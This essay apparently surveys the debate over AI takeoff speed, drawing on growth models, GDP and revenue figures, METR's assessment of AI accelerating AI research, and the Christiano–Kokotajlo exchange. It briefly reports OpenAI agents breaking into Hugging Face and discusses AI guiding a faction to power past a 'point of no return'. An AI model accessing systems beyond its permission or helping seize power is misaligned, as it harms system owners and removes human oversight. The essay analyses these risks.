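AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and recent modeling has focused on what happens when it does the rest of the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) considered AI that fully automates AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. They gave a 60% chance that the resulting acceleration would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one year. Their forecast is about capabilities, and economic output could lag far behind.

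Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model addresses a weakness in the economic side of Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson assumed that investment rises once investors recognize AI's potential, and he called his treatment of their incentives "hacky". Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, thought it better modeled how automation earns money that then pays for more chip factories. This directly affects measured output, because national accounts count a factory's construction as output before the factory has produced any chips.

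In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled AI research together with the rest of the economy. Advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these two effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They call this "explosive" growth, a different condition from Davidson's 30% threshold. In one simulation, where AI automates all software research and only 5% of other research, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. That leaves time for a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling only if output growth accelerates almost immediately.

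Automating research may not be enough without such links. Trammell and Korinek reviewed a range of growth models and found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research might not.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how Jones's bottlenecks could hold back research as well as output. In its model, efficiency determines how much AI labor is available, and capability determines the share α of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research. With human labor L and an elasticity of substitution σ, research capacity cannot exceed L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much AI labor there is. If only capability improves, there is too little AI labor to sustain the acceleration.

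With Davidson's elasticity of two-thirds, this is the same ceiling as in his 2023 model, which is eight times the human level when AI can do half of the tasks and 1,000 times when it can do 90%. With the elasticity of 0.37 that corresponds to Jones's figure, the ceilings are about 3 and 38 times. How much AI can speed up research before it can do all of the tasks therefore depends on the elasticity, which Davidson had to estimate from evidence he called "weakly-relevant".

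## Whether AI progress since 2022 fits a slow or a fast takeoff

World output shows no sign yet of either doubling. It grew 3.5% in 2025 and will grow about 3.1% in 2026, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, output would have to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If it grows 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, it would have to grow 81% in 2028. A doubling from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 would require growth of 19% a year.

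US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. But part of that growth came from building data centers, which count as output whether or not the AI they run later does useful work. Output per hour worked is a better measure of what AI adds. It rose 2.1% over the year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of its range for the past two years. The IMF sees AI investment adding to demand but considers it an open question whether higher productivity will follow.

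People who expect a slow takeoff and people who expect a fast one both predict ordinary economic growth until takeoff begins, so such growth does not by itself favor either view. It becomes informative only when combined with a view about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

### The argument after o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes then quoted Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff and wrote, "We're in the early stages of it." Kokotajlo disagreed, for much the same reason he had given Christiano in 2021. He expected output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. Rapid progress had made him expect superintelligence within a few years, probably too soon for weaker systems to double output first.

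Two years of ordinary growth have strengthened Kokotajlo's argument. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027 and output immediately began to double within a year, output would have grown only about 14% in the preceding four years. That is far short of the doubling Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff, so the takeoff would count as fast no matter how steadily AI had improved.

The weak point is the word "immediately", because superintelligence would still need factories, robots and power stations to raise measured output. If output grew by 10, 15, 25 and 30% in the four years after superintelligence arrived, it would double over that period without having doubled in any single year, and the takeoff would count as slow. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore depends on both how soon superintelligence arrives and how fast it could expand physical production. Teortaxes' remark makes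 more sense as a description of capabilities, which were rising step by step, than of output, which was not accelerating.

### What AI revenue implies

Another participant in the discussion thought the world was "right on the bubble" between slow and fast. As a proxy for the wealth AI creates, he used the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia, though he admitted it was a bad one. If that value kept doubling or tripling each year, a four-year doubling of output would come just before the first one-year doubling, but not if it quadrupled each year.

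The limit of about three comes from Christiano's reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which models total output as the sum of human and AI output. If human output grows 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has grown much faster. Fortune reported from a securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed to 47%, but that rate would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. It would have to fall to about 34% to come within the limit for a slow takeoff. If AI output as a whole grew 4.7-fold a year in the model, total output would rise only about 53% in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would be fast.

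But revenue is a poor proxy for output, and its growth can overstate or understate growth in output. One company can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Much of what it earns pays for chips and electricity, which are other companies' output. When a bank buys AI to do work its staff used to do, total output rises only if the staff then produce something else. On the other hand, a customer may gain far more from an AI system than it costs, and falling prices can hide a large increase in the work AI does. The model also leaves out the ways people and AI make each other more productive, which would slow the takeoff.

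Christiano thought the biggest question was how large AI revenue would become before AI transformed the world. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so AI revenue is still in the lower range.

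In the same reply Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with almost all of it on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. His probability of the abrupt scenarios that Yudkowsky's side describes had fallen below 10%. He therefore moved closer to Kokotajlo on the criterion but no closer to Yudkowsky on what the world would look like.

### Objections to the measure and to the name

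Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay against using GDP to measure takeoff. In his view, the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but after different delays and perhaps through different abilities. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build new products and factories around it. But a single system that cost a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power.

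Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate much until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example.

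Christiano's better objection is that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Anthropic's revenue has since shown that customers can adopt a new system within months, but measured productivity has not risen comparably. Economists have also found that major technologies such as the electric dynamo can slow growth at first, while companies pay to reorganize around them.

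Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are warning shots, whether people are aware of the risk, whether there are several powerful actors and many different AI systems, and how strange the world has become. Some of these conditions now hold. Several companies have models of similar strength, and OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The same events could therefore count as a slow takeoff under Kokotajlo's definition and a fast one under Christiano's.

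Critics have also long complained that "slow takeoff" is a misleading name, since Christiano's slow scenario is still very fast by ordinary standards. Some people prefer to contrast "smooth" with "sharp" takeoffs, but a smooth takeoff can still be short. One commenter imagined that superintelligence requires 10^34 operations of training and that the first AI able to transform the world requires 3 × 10^33. Developers could scale up smoothly through both levels and still cross the gap in a year. The commenter preferred "long duration" and "short duration". Those terms describe progress in capabilities better than "slow" and "fast" do, but neither pair specifies whether economic output doubles along the way.

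### How fast capabilities have risen

Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test of takeoff, but in 2021 they both gave probabilities for one capability. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem, which Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving.

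Yudkowsky's forecast gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano's did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one, a modest shift. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on a steady increase in scale. But a forecast about mathematics is only indirect evidence about the order of the two output doublings in Christiano's test.

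Broader measures also show faster progress. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that, in an early 2026 update, this length doubled about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with every seven months in the original estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

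The cause of the acceleration matters more to the takeoff debate than its size, because the acceleration may compound if AI is speeding up the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on this question. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

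Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated what a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labor must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, because algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) raised this to perhaps 10 times because ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. A simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

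The calculation is sensitive to the weight given to labor. If labor counted for one-third and experiments for two-thirds, the same doubling would require labor to be 8 to 27 times as productive, even if ideas did not get harder to find. That would make it less plausible that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and then held that pace. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. The two companies may have each sped up once because they adopted the same training method at different times, in which case the acceleration need not continue. The public data fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's, and the evidence that might distinguish the two is redacted.

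A similar dispute surrounds pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text they have not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated with a colleague that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

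gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the break to a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, progress should slow again once the backlog is gone. The measure is also incomplete. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss therefore does not mean that capabilities are rising seven times as fast.

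The main evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements can be true if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because AI may then be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady.

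### Whether capabilities are reaching the economy

Even a rapid rise in capabilities might not produce either doubling soon. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable expectation. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That gap matters for the evidence above because mathematics contests, coding tests and much of METR's data concern checkable tasks.

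Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modeled faster change. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. At that rate output takes about five years to double, which is too long even for a slow takeoff. The economy would probably be close, though, because four years of 19% growth would be enough.

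AI probably has not reached the starting point of Davidson's measure, which is 20% of cognitive tasks weighted by pay. AI has advanced furthest in software, but computer and mathematical jobs accounted for only about 6% of US wages in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. To reach 20%, AI would also have to be able to automate much of the work in fields such as customer service, writing, accounting and design. It may already have the skills for some of that work, but nobody has shown that it also meets Davidson's conditions on profitability and chip supply for a fifth of cognitive work.

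Suppose that AI can nevertheless already do 20% of cognitive work, and that it will be able to do all of it three years from now, in line with Davidson's median. Interpolating between the median growth rates in his simulations implies that world output should now be growing about 20% a year, compared with the actual 3.1%. Either AI is further from full automation than this assumes, or its abilities are reaching the economy much more slowly than in the model, which leaves out delays in adoption. If full automation is three years away, delays of that size make it very unlikely that output will double over four years before then. Takeoff could then be slow only if output accelerated gradually after AI became able to do all cognitive work.
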